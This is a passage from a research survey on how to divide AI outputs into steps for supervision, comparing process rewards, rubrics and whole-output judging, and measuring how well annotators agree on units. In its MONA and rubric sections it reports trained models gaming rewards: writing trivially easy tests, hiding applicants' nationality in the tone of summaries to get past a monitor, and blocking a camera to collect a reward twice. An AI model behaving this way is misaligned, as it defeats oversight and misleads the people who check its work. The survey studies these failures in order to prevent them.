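The all-labels model can also guide another model as it writes a call, by scoring several candidates for each part and keeping the best. On a standard benchmark, this raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average from 82.8 to 85.6 percent. Scoring more candidates for each part generally helped, but keeping more unfinished calls at each stage helped less and sometimes lowered accuracy. Lin and colleagues explain that a call with the wrong function name cannot be repaired, so continuing it wastes effort. The first-error convention therefore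 suits function calls well.

A correct function call can still be a bad action. For example, the agent planning the workshop could choose the right function and enter the right number of people and the right date, but spend €380 that it doesn't have.

### Steps fixed in advance

A designer can also decide on the steps before the system runs, much as an outline fixes the sections of a report. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) did this in *Iterated Decomposition* at Ought, which had argued for supervising processes. One of their tasks was to find out which placebo a medical trial had used. The simplest way to divide this task is to have a language model first find the most relevant section of the trial's paper and then answer from that section.

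The designer runs this on papers with known answers and inspects the sub-tasks' results wherever the final answer is wrong. If the model found the right section but misread it, the error is in the second sub-task. The designer then improves that sub-task, perhaps by splitting it so that the model first lists the paper's experiments and then considers each one separately. The designer repeats this process until the results are good enough or the budget runs out. Step size varies within one task because the designer makes steps smaller only where the model fails.

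Accuracy rose from 25 to 65 percent on placebos, from 53 to 70 percent on whether participants had followed their treatment, and from 38 to 69 percent on questions about language-technology papers. Reppert and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to helping the model cope with long documents, which was a greater weakness in 2023 than it is now. The method also requires correct answers to test against, and doing each sub-task well doesn't guarantee a correct final answer. Reppert and colleagues cite a study by Press and others in which models that had answered every sub-question correctly still got the full question wrong about 40 percent of the time.

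#### Step length and planning ahead

The length of a step can also determine what an agent learns to plan for. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, worked at Google DeepMind on reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers didn't want. They were most concerned with hacks that take several steps, since each step may look harmless. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours actions that lead to high rewards later on:

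$$\max\ \mathbb{E}\big[r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots\big]$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for step $i$, and $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that can make later rewards count for less. MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, drops all the later terms:

$$\max\ \big(r_i^{I} + r_i^{A}\big)$$

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer in advance.

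Farquhar and colleagues count a step as finished when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment that it could react to. Ten pages of uninterrupted reasoning are therefore one step. Under MONA, an agent gains nothing from setting up a trick for a later step, but it can still gain from a trick within the current step.

The MONA paper tests its method in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on how much they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests so simple that poor code could pass. It earned more reward than the model trained with MONA, but its code did worse on a separate set of good tests.

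In the second setting, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. In the constructed data, nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. The ordinary model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the rewritten text. It described the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality didn't catch this. The MONA model scored about as well as a model can without using nationality.

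The first two settings each have exactly two steps. In the third, a small grid where an agent pushes boxes into a hole, the researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent was trained to look. The agent was supposed to push in one box, but it could block a camera with the other box and collect the reward twice. Looking further ahead made this trick more likely, but when the overseer's estimates were poor, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task well at all.

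None of these experiments changed the length of the steps. Farquhar and colleagues argue that shortening the steps has much the same effect as looking fewer steps ahead, and the definition supports this. If the programming model had written its tests and code together for one combined reward, the trick with the easy tests would have fitted inside a single step, and MONA would not have discouraged it. They advise using the largest step that the overseer can judge accurately, while keeping it well below the size at which a single step could do unacceptable harm. These reasons for choosing a step size don't depend on where a thought or a claim ends.

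MONA also rules out the approach of StepWiser and FunPRM, which score a step by how well sampled completions turn out. When Farquhar and colleagues based the overseer's approval on a sampled completion of the loan task, the model went back to hiding nationality in its summaries. Summaries that contained this hidden information led to better decisions, so they earned more approval.

### Turns and functional segments

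The obvious step in a conversation is the turn, which *Dialogue Act Annotation with the ISO 24617-2 Standard* (Bunt, Petukhova and colleagues, 2017) defines as what one speaker produces between two periods of inactivity. A turn may contain several utterances, which are roughly sentences. The international standard described in the chapter divides a conversation into functional segments rather than turns or utterances. These are the smallest stretches in which a speaker does something, such as ask a question, apologise or play for time. Linguists call these activities dialogue acts.

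In one of the chapter's examples, a traveller asks when the first train to the airport leaves on Sunday. The other speaker repeats the words of the question, breaks off to say "let me see", and then gives the time, 6.16. This reply contains three functional segments. The first is the repeated words, which show that the speaker understood the question. The second is "let me see", which the speaker says to gain time. The third is the answer, which is everything except "let me see", so it has a gap in the middle and overlaps the first segment.

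Placing boundaries in a text can't produce these three units, because boundaries divide it into consecutive pieces that don't overlap. Sullivan and Koller's definition of a process reward model doesn't allow for them either. A functional segment can even span two turns, because two speakers may each contribute part of it. *Dialogue Act Segmentation for Vietnamese Human-Human Conversational Texts* (2017) gives an example in which one segment combines two messages.

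Because each unit has one function, a checker can test whether 6.16 is right and ignore "let me see". The standard also links each answer to its question, much as an argument tree links a premise to its claim. The original version sorts dialogue acts into nine kinds, such as carrying out the task, giving feedback and managing turns. The second edition, ISO's *Language resource management* (2020), adds two more. This detail makes the standard harder to apply. According to *Mapping the Dialog Act Annotations of the LEGO Corpus* (2016), even people find it hard to identify functional segments, and converting older collections of dialogue takes a lot of manual work.

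### Training on one turn, several turns or the whole conversation

Units larger than a turn matter when success depends on an exchange, as in a negotiation. *SDPO* (Ma, Kong and colleagues, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model for simulated conversations between two characters, each with a private goal. The method builds on Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one more probable.

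The researchers began with conversations in which the model had scored below 7 out of 10 on its goal. In each one, GPT-4o picked a turn that mattered for the goal and could have gone better. The model then continued the conversation five times from just before that turn, and the researchers kept the best continuation if it beat the original. GPT-4o then chose the stretch that had made the new version better, and the researchers paired it with an equally long stretch of the original.

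The table gives the average goal score after training on stretches of different lengths.

| Stretch compared in training | Talking to itself | Talking to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 7.81 | 7.53 |
| One turn | 7.95 | 7.80 |
| Three turns | 8.40 | 8.10 |
| Five turns | 8.34 | 8.09 |
| Length chosen by GPT-4o | 8.56 | 8.13 |
| Everything from the poor turn onward | 8.19 | 7.97 |

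Several turns clearly worked better than one, and stopping before the end worked better than including everything. Much of what follows a good move is pleasantries. The evidence for choosing the length separately for each conversation is weaker. GPT-4o chose three turns 89 percent of the time, so the resulting training data hardly differed from the data with a fixed length of three. Ma and colleagues tested each model only once, and the lead over the fixed length was 0.03 points when the model talked to GPT-4o.

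The two stretches have the same length for a mathematical reason. In the formula behind the method, every turn adds the same unknown constant, $\beta \log Z$, to its stretch's score. Comparing a better stretch of $T_w$ turns with a worse one of $T_l$ turns leaves

$$(T_w - T_l)\,\beta \log Z$$

which disappears only if the lengths are equal. In two of the experiments with unequal lengths, the trained model could no longer hold a conversation. The last row of the table also compares stretches of unequal length, which may explain part of its lower score. But conversations don't go wrong in equal lengths. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the worse stretch may include turns with nothing wrong in them, or miss some of the bad ones.

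Even the starting point is uncertain, because a turn that could have gone better isn't wrong in the way a line of algebra can be. Three of the researchers checked 40 of GPT-4o's choices and rated about a quarter ambiguous.

### Two acceptable turns that contradict each other

Suppose a customer asks a caterer's AI assistant whether the workshop lunch will be free of nuts, and the assistant replies that the kitchen never uses them. The customer then asks what is for dessert, and the assistant says almond cake. Each reply is clear and polite and answers the question, so a checker that reads one turn at a time could accept all four turns. But the two replies contradict each other, and a guest with a nut allergy might end up in hospital.

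Pairing each question with its answer doesn't help, because the two replies end up in different steps. The standard's links between answers and questions don't help either, because they connect each reply only to its own question. A three-turn stretch contains both replies if it begins with the first, but in a longer conversation the contradictory replies could be much further apart. Twenty assistant turns form 190 pairs that might conflict.

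A checker that judges each turn against the turns before it would detect the conflict at the fourth turn and reject that turn. But if almond cake is on the menu, the fourth turn is true and the second is the dangerous mistake. The checker needs the menu to determine this. A judge can give the whole conversation one low score without identifying which reply was wrong, but training on that score would discourage the true statement about the cake as much as the false one about the kitchen.

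## The case for judging open-ended work as a whole

The fourth view is that a checker should judge open-ended work as a whole, because dividing it first can hide what matters most. A checker has to read both of the caterer's replies to notice that they conflict, and the whole plan to see that the agent never invited anyone.

Judging the whole also requires less labeling. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives the example of a compliance assistant that reaches a regulatory verdict through 12 steps of legal reasoning. Process supervision needs a label for each of the 12 steps, while outcome supervision needs only one for the verdict.

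### Why DeepSeek set process reward models aside

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model. Its appendix on failed attempts gives three reasons why process reward models may not succeed. First, developers struggle to say exactly what a small step is when the reasoning can be of any kind. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, since labels from models may be poor and people can't label enough steps. Third, a model in training learns to exploit a learned reward model, and retraining the reward model takes more computing power and complicates the process.

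The DeepSeek researchers add that their failures don't prove such methods can't work. Like Liu, Xu and colleagues in their survey, they found process reward models more useful for ranking answers and guiding a search than for large-scale reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning, the benefit was too small to justify the extra computation, though they give no figures.

DeepSeek's researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first version of their R1 model, by rewarding correct final answers. They used simple rules to compare a mathematical answer with the known one or to run a program's tests. They suspected that reasoning patterns defined by people would limit what the model could discover. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. A model can therefore learn long chains of reasoning without anyone defining a step.

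This success is weaker evidence about essays. DeepSeek trained the model with GRPO, which Sullivan and Koller proved equivalent to using a process reward model with hidden step boundaries, so the training may have credited parts of an answer separately. The researchers also rejected learned outcome reward models for reasoning tasks, again because models exploit them. For writing, where no simple rule can check the result, they used a learned model that scored whole responses. They limited it to the last 400 of 1,700 rounds in the final stage of training, because the model being trained could learn to exploit it over more rounds. They describe large-scale reinforcement learning on such tasks as an open problem.

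### Failed process rewards in deductive reasoning

Process rewards can fail even when the steps are easy to define. In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) gave models puzzles about restaurant prices, with clues such as "two beef burritos cost 12 dollars less than two crab cakes." The model starts from a known price and works through a chain of clues to the price in the question. Half of the puzzles are missing a link, so the correct answer is "Unknown". A second set of puzzles uses if-then statements instead of prices.

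The researchers split the reasoning at sentence ends, line breaks and tags that marked each step. Some of their process rewards came from a language model acting as judge, some from comparing intermediate values with the correct ones, and some from entropy. They tried process rewards alone and mixed with the outcome reward. None of these designs gave a useful learning signal for any of the three models on either set of puzzles.

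Vague boundaries can't fully explain this, because each step in a price puzzle finds the price of one dish, and that price is either right or wrong. Liu, Dhole and colleagues blame the difficulty of designing a suitable reward for each step. Even a plausible reward for the price puzzles did not suit the logic puzzles. But they report no scores for these attempts, and their models were small, with at most 3 billion parameters. The failure also isn't universal, since step scores did help FaithMed's medical agent.

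Outcome rewards alone also failed on the price puzzles. GRPO learns by comparing several answers to the same question, so it learns nothing when all of them are equally wrong. After this training, all three models answered "Unknown" every time, which was right for half of the puzzles. When the researchers added a complete correct solution to each group of answers, accuracy rose to 99.3 percent for one model and to 65.7 and 60.6 percent for the others. This method scores whole solutions, but unlike an outcome score alone, it also shows the model a full line of correct reasoning.

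### Working out step scores from totals

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, process supervision reduces the number of outputs needed by only a limited amount, even though it gives more information about each one.

Their method resembles working out the prices on a menu from old restaurant bills that list the dishes but show only the total. One bill isn't enough, but many bills with different combinations of dishes are. In the same way, the method looks for step rewards whose sums best match the total scores:

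$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r}\sum_{(\tau,R)}\big(r(\tau)-R\big)^2$$

Here $R$ is the total score of output $\tau$, and $r(\tau)$ is the sum of the estimated rewards for its steps. A developer can then train a model on these estimates as if a checker had scored every step. The main theorem limits the error in the average reward that the estimates predict for a new model $\pi$:

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

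$J(\pi)$ is the model's true average reward, $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the estimate, $H$ is the number of steps and $n$ is the number of scored outputs. $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails, and $\lesssim$ omits a constant factor. If the number of steps doubles and nothing else changes, the same guarantee requires eight times as many scored outputs. This is a large increase, but the requirement grows much more slowly than one that doubles with every added step.

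The remaining quantity, $C$, measures how well the old data cover what the new model does. It is the largest ratio, across all situations and choices, of the new model's probability of making a choice to the old model's. If the new model is twice as likely as the old one to make each of 20 independent choices, it is about a million times as likely to make all 20, but $C$ is only 2. Many earlier analyses depended on the larger number.

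The theorem assumes that the total is the sum of the step rewards, that the true reward function is among the candidates, and that $C$ isn't too large. It also assumes that the current situation contains everything that affects what happens next, regardless of how the model reached it. If many routes pass through the same situation, the data combine similar beginnings with different endings, so an overestimate for the beginning can't always cancel an underestimate for the ending.

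Essays fit these assumptions badly. A later paragraph can depend on anything before it, so the situation has to include the whole prefix, and once two prefixes differ, they stay different. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie acknowledge that when a language model's choices are single tokens, $C$ is essentially as large as the ratio for whole outputs. Rewards also don't just add up in an argument, because one bad inference can ruin the conclusion. The theorem also leaves the problem of defining steps unsolved, since someone has to divide the output into $H$ steps before estimating a reward for each.

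Jia, Rakhlin and Xie also studied rewards estimated from sampled completions, which StepWiser uses. They proved that rewarding the change in the chance of success after each step leads to the same best behaviour as rewarding the outcome. Rewarding the chance of success itself can lead to worse behaviour. This supports StepWiser's choice to compare the chance of success before and after a chunk.

### How the outcome loses track of early steps

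Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, shows that outcomes can be a very poor guide to the quality of early steps. An answer may be wrong despite a good opening, or right because a later step corrected a bad one. Each additional step therefore weakens the connection between an early step and the final result.

The paper measures this with a number $\eta$ between 0 and 1, the largest share of the difference between a good and a bad beginning that can survive each later step. If $\Delta^2$ is the size of the difference just after step $t$, at most $\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2$ of it remains in the outcome. The number of outcomes needed to tell whether step $t$ was good is at least

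$$n \ge \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2}{\eta^{H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable error, adding together the rates of false alarms and misses. The table shows this minimum when $\Delta^2$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.1.

| Steps between the error and the outcome | Outcomes needed if $\eta = 0.9$ | Outcomes needed if $\eta = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24 | 287 |
| 20 | 67 | about 10,000 |
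| 50 | about 1,600 | about 450 million |
| 100 | about 305,000 | about $2.5 \times 10^{16}$ |

Sampling more continuations from the same point has limited benefit because they tend to contain the same mistakes. If their results have a correlation of $\rho$, even an unlimited number of continuations gives only as much information as $1/\rho$ independent ones. Emadi measured a correlation of about 0.49 on grade-school mathematics problems, which limits the information to that of about two independent continuations.

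Checking along the way shortens the distance the signal has to travel. With a check after every $k$ steps, no step is more than $k$ steps from the next check. For a 100-step output with $\eta = 0.9$, checking every tenth step reduces the worst-case minimum from about 305,000 examples to 24. If every step loses information at the same rate, even spacing is best. Otherwise, the checks should be closer together where the loss is faster. The number of checks has to grow almost in proportion to output length to keep the number of examples manageable.

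These checks have to evaluate the state of the work so far, because labelling the tenth step as correct or incorrect on its own might show nothing about the first nine. The result therefore supports judging prefixes at regular intervals rather than a sample of isolated steps.

Emadi explains that the two theories are compatible, because $C$ can grow exponentially with the number of steps in long chains like those in *The Critical Horizon*. But neither theory settles how to judge an essay. Emadi assumes that the outcome is either right or wrong, and leaves graded quality and ways of estimating $\eta$ from data to future work.

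The paper also gives two reasons to judge the whole. First, some work can't be inspected along the way, because a proof step that looks wrong alone may be valid in context. Second, adding up step scores can hide a mistake, as FunPRM's averaging can. If each of 100 steps independently has a 99 percent chance of being correct, the whole chain has only a 37 percent chance of being correct.

### Rubrics divide the judgement by quality

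For writing and research reports, the practical alternative to scoring steps is usually a rubric, a list of criteria for judging the whole output. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes this as breaking quality down into explicit criteria. A rubric therefore still divides the judgement into parts, but each criterion applies to the whole output rather than to one passage.

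A rubric for a report on the speed limit might include criteria for whether the figures match the city's records, whether the report covers other causes of the fall in deaths, and whether it answers the user's question. A grader using the second criterion would notice the missing discussion of traffic levels and safer cars, even if the outline had no section for it.

Rubrics can also leave the choice of method to the model. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) uses them to train models that build interactive applications. Each rubric item is a requirement that a checker can test separately, such as a panel opening when the user clicks a button. Any code that meets the requirement passes, however the model organised it.

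When there is no correct answer to compare with, reinforcement learning can use a rubric score as the reward. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes a method called QuRL that writes criteria for each question from web sources and uses them as rewards in GRPO. A rubric can also be combined with steps, as in SH-PRM. There, the larger model gained more from more detailed criteria than from dividing the report into sections.

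But models can exploit rubrics too. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and scientific tasks with a language model checking the criteria. They compared its judgements with those of three stronger models. When the checker was weak, its scores rose sharply during training, but the stronger models' scores did not show the same improvement. The checker repeatedly gave credit for criteria with several parts when the response met only some of them. Splitting such criteria might help, but as with atomic claims, someone has to decide where to stop.

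Better checkers reduced the problem, but even with strong ones, rubrics could favour responses that judges working without a rubric considered worse overall. The gains were mostly in completeness and in criteria that require something to be present, while factual correctness, concision and relevance declined. A model can satisfy "mentions other causes" with one vague sentence, so a long list of such criteria rewards many vague sentences.

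These results suggest that judging each quality separately can also miss how good the whole response is. *Open Rubric System* (2026) argues that scoring each response on its own, one criterion at a time, makes it hard to tell good responses apart and easy to game the score. For example, two reports might both meet all ten criteria in a rubric even though one is much better. The paper's method therefore compares two responses directly, using criteria adapted to the case.

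### The reply from step-wise oversight

The main objection to judging only the result is that a faulty process can produce a good result. In *ProcessBench*, experts found faulty steps in many solutions with correct answers. The problem is worse when outcome rewards teach a model to hide something, as in the MONA experiment on loan decisions.

This objection has less force against a judge who reads the whole text. In an essay, the reasoning is part of the product, so a careful reader can see when the evidence doesn't support the conclusion. The survey also describes rubrics for mathematics that penalise faulty reasoning even when the answer is correct. But many judges see only part of the work. DeepSeek's reward model for helpfulness, for example, assessed only the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning that led to it.

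DeepSeek's training also shows that reasoning can become hard to read when nobody judges it. The version rewarded only for final answers and basic formatting sometimes mixed English with Chinese in its reasoning. The researchers later added a reward for keeping to one language. This slightly lowered performance, but the tradeoff is probably worthwhile for anyone who needs to check the reasoning.

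A whole-output score also doesn't show where the problem is. A rubric narrows the search, but someone told that a 30-page report "overstates its evidence" still has to find the passage. The judge could quote the relevant text for each failed criterion, choosing where each passage starts and ends after reading the output instead of before. In the speed-limit argument, the judge could quote all three sentences to show the causal leap. Quoting can't locate an omission, such as a report's failure to mention other causes.

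## Do independent readers find the same units?

If steps are present in a text, trained readers who work separately should mark the same ones. Researchers test this by giving several annotators the same text and written guidelines, then measuring how well their marks match. Mathet, Widlöcher and Métivier (2015), in *The Unified and Holistic Method Gamma (γ) for Inter-Annotator Agreement Measure*, point out that such a score measures how close annotators are to each other rather than to the truth. Annotators can agree and all be wrong, but if they can't agree, a checker that evaluates "the steps" of an essay is evaluating one reader's version of them.

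### Measuring agreement on boundaries

Annotators sometimes agree by luck, so researchers usually correct for chance. The best-known correction is kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

Here $A_o$ is the share of items on which the annotators agree, and $A_e$ is the share expected by chance. In the student essays studied by Stab and Gurevych, annotators agreed on whether a sentence contained a claim 88.9 percent of the time, and on whether it contained a premise 91.6 percent of the time. The kappas are much further apart, at 0.64 for claims and 0.83 for premises. Most sentences contain no claim, so chance would produce about 70 percent agreement on claims, compared with about 50 percent on premises.

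Kappa needs a fixed list of items, such as sentences, that every annotator labels. Annotators who choose their own units produce different lists. One workaround is to compare their labels word by word, but Mathet and colleagues show that this can hide a disagreement.

Suppose two annotators, Anna and Ben, mark the speed-limit argument. Both mark the first sentence as a premise (8 words) and "the new limit saved ten lives" as the claim (6 words). Anna marks the whole second sentence as one premise of 13 words. Ben splits it at the comma into two premises, one of 8 words about the fall in deaths and one of 5 words, "a drop of 25 percent". They give every word the same label, so a word-by-word kappa is 1, even though Anna has three units and Ben has four. Comparing labels sentence by sentence would also miss the difference.

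Krippendorff (2014), in *Agreement when Unitizing and Coding Finite Continua*, compares the units themselves, using a measure called unitized alpha:

$$\alpha_U = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

The observed disagreement, $D_o$, is the average difference between overlapping units, taken over every pair with one unit from each annotator. If we ignore the units' types, the difference between two units is the number of words that are in only one of them. Anna's long premise differs from Ben's 8-word premise by 5 words and from his 5-word premise by 8. The other two pairs match exactly, so $D_o = (0+5+8+0)/4 = 3.25$.

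The expected disagreement, $D_e$, is the average difference that would result from pairing the same units at random positions, regardless of who marked them. When types are ignored, it depends only on the units' lengths $L$:

$$D_e = \frac{\sum L^2}{\sum L} = \frac{458}{54} \approx 8.48$$

Alpha is therefore $1 - 3.25/8.48$, or about 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. If Ben had left "a drop of 25 percent" unmarked instead of making it a separate premise, alpha would be 0.81. That one choice has a large effect because the text is short, but the example shows that alpha detects a difference that kappa misses.

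Research on dividing texts by topic has its own measures, most of which compare a program's boundaries with a reference version. Counting only exact matches treats a boundary that is one word off as harshly as one in the wrong paragraph. Pevzner and Hearst (2002), in *A Critique and Improvement of an Evaluation Metric for Text Segmentation*, call the smaller mistake a near miss. Their measure, WindowDiff, slides a window of fixed size along the text and counts how often the two versions have different numbers of boundaries inside it:

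$$\text{WindowDiff} = \frac{1}{N-k}\sum_{i=1}^{N-k} \mathbf{1}\big[\,b_A(i,i+k) \neq b_B(i,i+k)\,\big]$$

Here $N$ is the length of the text, $k$ is the size of the window, and $b_A$ and $b_B$ count the boundaries each version has between two positions. The bracket is 1 when the two counts differ and 0 when they match, so a perfect score is 0. With a five-word window, Ben's extra boundary affects 5 of the 23 windows in the 28-word argument, which gives 0.22. If he had matched Anna's boundaries except for placing one a word later, only 2 windows would differ, giving 0.09.

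WindowDiff suits applications where a boundary in roughly the right place is good enough. But Mathet and colleagues note that it does not correct for chance, so a good score may only mean that the text has few boundaries.

### How well annotators agree on argument units

Some of the better agreement between readers comes from persuasive essays. Stab and Gurevych had three annotators mark 80 essays, following 31 pages of guidelines. Their agreement, measured by unitized alpha, was 0.77 across all unit types. It was above 0.8 for major claims and premises but only 0.52 for ordinary claims, partly because one annotator often didn't split sentences that contained both a claim and a premise.

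Agreement was lower in *A Corpus for Argumentative Writing Support in German* (Wambsganss, Niklaus and colleagues, 2020), where three native speakers annotated 50 student peer reviews of business models. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.55 on whether a sentence contained a claim and 0.51 on whether it contained a premise. Unitized alpha, which also accounts for where units begin and end, was 0.44 for claims and 0.48 for premises. The researchers conclude that annotators identified boundaries less precisely than types. That is plausible, but the two sets of scores come from different formulas, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much harder the boundaries were to identify.

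The researchers also examined the boundary disagreements in ten of the reviews. Some annotators included words such as "because" or "I think that" in a unit, while others left them out. Annotators differed over final punctuation, and sometimes they missed the first or last letter of a word. Few of these differences would change whether a checker judged the unit true. More seriously, annotators often disagreed about what a unit does in the argument. When one annotator had marked a unit as a claim, another called it a premise about a third of the time.

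Habernal and Gurevych had three annotators mark web texts about education topics, such as public versus private schooling. Agreement, measured by unitized alpha, was 0.48 overall. It was 0.60 for comments and forum posts but only 0.09 for articles and blog posts, although just 16 of these longer texts were in the final round of annotation. In one comment, a parent explains a preference for public schools. One annotator marked two premises, that children form links with their community and that they learn to contribute to society. Another marked the same passage as a single premise about cultural diversity. A checker could reasonably use either reading, but two checkers using different readings would be judging different steps.

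The highest score comes from the Chinese school essays in *Towards Comprehensive Argument Analysis in Education* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), where kappa on boundaries was 0.95. But the two experts had an easier task. They received sentences already labelled by their role in the argument and decided which neighbouring ones belonged together, grouping 4,726 sentences into 3,458 units. No boundary could fall inside a sentence, so they could not disagree the way Anna and Ben did. When annotators then linked these units using 14 kinds of relation, kappa was 0.68.

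How well annotators appear to agree can depend heavily on the measure. For *The GDN-CC Dataset* (Lequeu, Labat and colleagues, 2026), five annotators specializing in political science divided contributions to a French public consultation into single-topic units. WindowDiff averaged 0.09, which looks almost perfect. The researchers also calculated F1, a score from 0 to 1 that here reflects how many of each annotator's units have a match in the other's version. F1 was 0.72 when the overlap between matching units had to cover at least half of each, and 0.42 when the units had to be identical.

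The good WindowDiff score is less impressive because no contribution was longer than 600 characters. In a text of 100 tokens, with the 15-token window the researchers used, missing a boundary completely would usually add only 15/85, or about 0.18, to the score.

#### Why the scores can't be ranked

| Study | Where boundaries could fall | Measure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stab and Gurevych | Between any two words | Unitized alpha | 0.77 |
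| Wambsganss and colleagues | Between any two words | Unitized alpha | 0.44 (claims), 0.48 (premises) |
| Habernal and Gurevych | At sentence ends by default | Unitized alpha | 0.48 |
| Ren and colleagues | Only at sentence ends | Kappa | 0.95 |
| Lequeu and colleagues | Between any two words | WindowDiff | 0.09 (0 is perfect) |

The studies in this table used different texts, types of unit and measures, and gave annotators different choices, so their scores don't show that Chinese essays have clearer units than German reviews. Even two unitized alphas may not be comparable. Habernal and Gurevych got 0.54 for claims when they joined all their documents into one long text before calculating alpha, but only 0.25 when they calculated it for each document and took the average. Krippendorff has also revised the formula over the years, and the web and essay studies used a version from 2004.

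Guidelines can raise agreement by leaving annotators fewer choices. Habernal and Gurevych told their annotators to mark whole sentences unless a sentence contained more than one part of the argument or the software had split the sentences wrongly. The speed-limit argument has 27 gaps between words but only two between sentences. Annotators who follow such a rule will often put a boundary in the same place, even if they would have disagreed about the clauses. Since agreement on the web texts was only 0.48, much of the disagreement there was probably about which sentences to mark and how to group them.

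### Agreement on units in conversation

Conversations have no paragraph breaks, and speakers often change the subject gradually. In *When F1 Fails*, Coen (2025) compared eight collections of dialogues used to test programs that divide conversations by topic. The collections don't share a definition of a boundary. One was made by joining unrelated dialogues, so its boundaries are mostly the joins. In another, a boundary is where the conversation moves to a different section of a source document.

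These differences affect the scores. Coen found that changing only how readily a program placed boundaries affected its score more than switching to a different method. Programs that ignored meaning could score competitively if they produced about the right number of boundaries. A program can therefore appear to agree with human readers because it divides a conversation as finely as they do, even if it doesn't find the same changes of topic.

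Coen also cites a 2012 study by Kazantseva and Szpakowicz in which readers who divided texts by topic agreed poorly overall but much better on the most prominent breaks. Some boundaries may therefore be clear to nearly everyone, while others depend on the reader. This result is more encouraging for a checker that judges whole sections than for one that judges single claims.

In *Inter-annotator agreement in spoken language annotation*, three experts divided a spontaneous Spanish conversation into the smallest pieces of information they could find. They agreed most, with alphas above 0.8, on expressions such as "well" and "you know?", which help to manage the conversation. These expressions are easy to recognise but contain nothing for a checker to judge.

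Units with more content can be harder to separate. In the paper's example, a speaker says they don't like one supermarket's products and prefer another's, with no pause in the transcript. One annotator might treat this as a single unit and another as two. A checker would face the same choice if an AI assistant rejected one option and recommended another in the same sentence.

### Language models as annotators

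A language model can apply the same guidelines to thousands of texts, so it could in principle replace human annotators. On the French consultation, Lequeu and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 reached an F1 of 0.75 when asked to extract the units. A much smaller French model reached 0.82 after training on the human annotations. The humans scored 0.72 against one another on a similar measure, so these models seem to reproduce an annotator's units about as well as another person would.

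Ren and colleagues used a stricter test on the Chinese essays, counting a unit only if its boundaries and type were both exactly right. GPT-4, now an old model, scored between 27 and 33 percent, even when the prompt included examples. The best of the smaller models the researchers trained on the annotated essays scored 58.5 percent. Training helped in both projects, which suggests that the small models learned the annotators' conventions as well as something about arguments. A capable general model should have needed less help to find the units if they were obvious from the text.

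Newer studies report high agreement between models and people, but mostly on tasks easier than finding boundaries. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026), a model and two people labelled the same segments of chatbot answers as argument, editorial comment or structural text. Raw agreement ranged from 82 to 94 percent, depending on the label and the pair of annotators, and the model agreed with the people about as well as the two people agreed with each other. Because they all labelled the same segments, the result is only weak evidence about whether they would have divided the answers in the same places.

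In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), a model annotated 25 records of AI agents at work by turning each into a graph of linked items, and three experts reviewed the annotations. The experts agreed with the model 95.7 percent of the time and with one another 92.6 percent of the time. But approving an annotation is easier than producing the same one independently. If agreeing with the model meant approving its annotation, experts who approved 95.7 percent of items at random would agree with one another about 91.8 percent of the time. The paper reports an agreement score of 0.853 after correcting for chance, but the correction assumes chance agreement is only 50 percent.

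### Loose guidelines or no natural units?

Low agreement could mean that a text has no natural units, or only that the guidelines were too vague. Trautmann and colleagues tried two sets of guidelines with the same three experts. Under the first set, the experts marked the shortest stretch of a sentence that made an argument on its own. Alpha was 0.51, using a later formula that also counts agreement on what to leave unmarked. The median unit length ranged from 9 words for one expert to 16 for another.

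The researchers then required each unit to complete a template saying that people should support or oppose something "because" of the unit's words. Alpha rose to 0.61, and the experts' median lengths moved to between 15 and 17 words, so vague guidelines had caused some of the disagreement. But the experts also marked fewer and longer units. The template may have helped them recognise arguments, but it also set the size of a unit, which the text alone had not determined.

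Agreement on the web texts was much lower for articles and blog posts than for comments. Vague guidelines can't easily explain the difference, because the same annotators used the same guidelines for both. The longer texts seem to have been harder to divide, though the sample was small. Agreement also tended to fall with length among the comments, with a correlation of −0.64. This matters for step-wise oversight because a checker most needs to divide the work when an output is long.

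But *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) warns that low agreement doesn't automatically mean low-quality labels, and that high agreement shows only that the process is reliable. Anna's and Ben's versions of the speed-limit argument could both support a good check. The argument-unit studies didn't have checkers judge different annotators' units, so they don't show how often a boundary disagreement would have changed the verdict.

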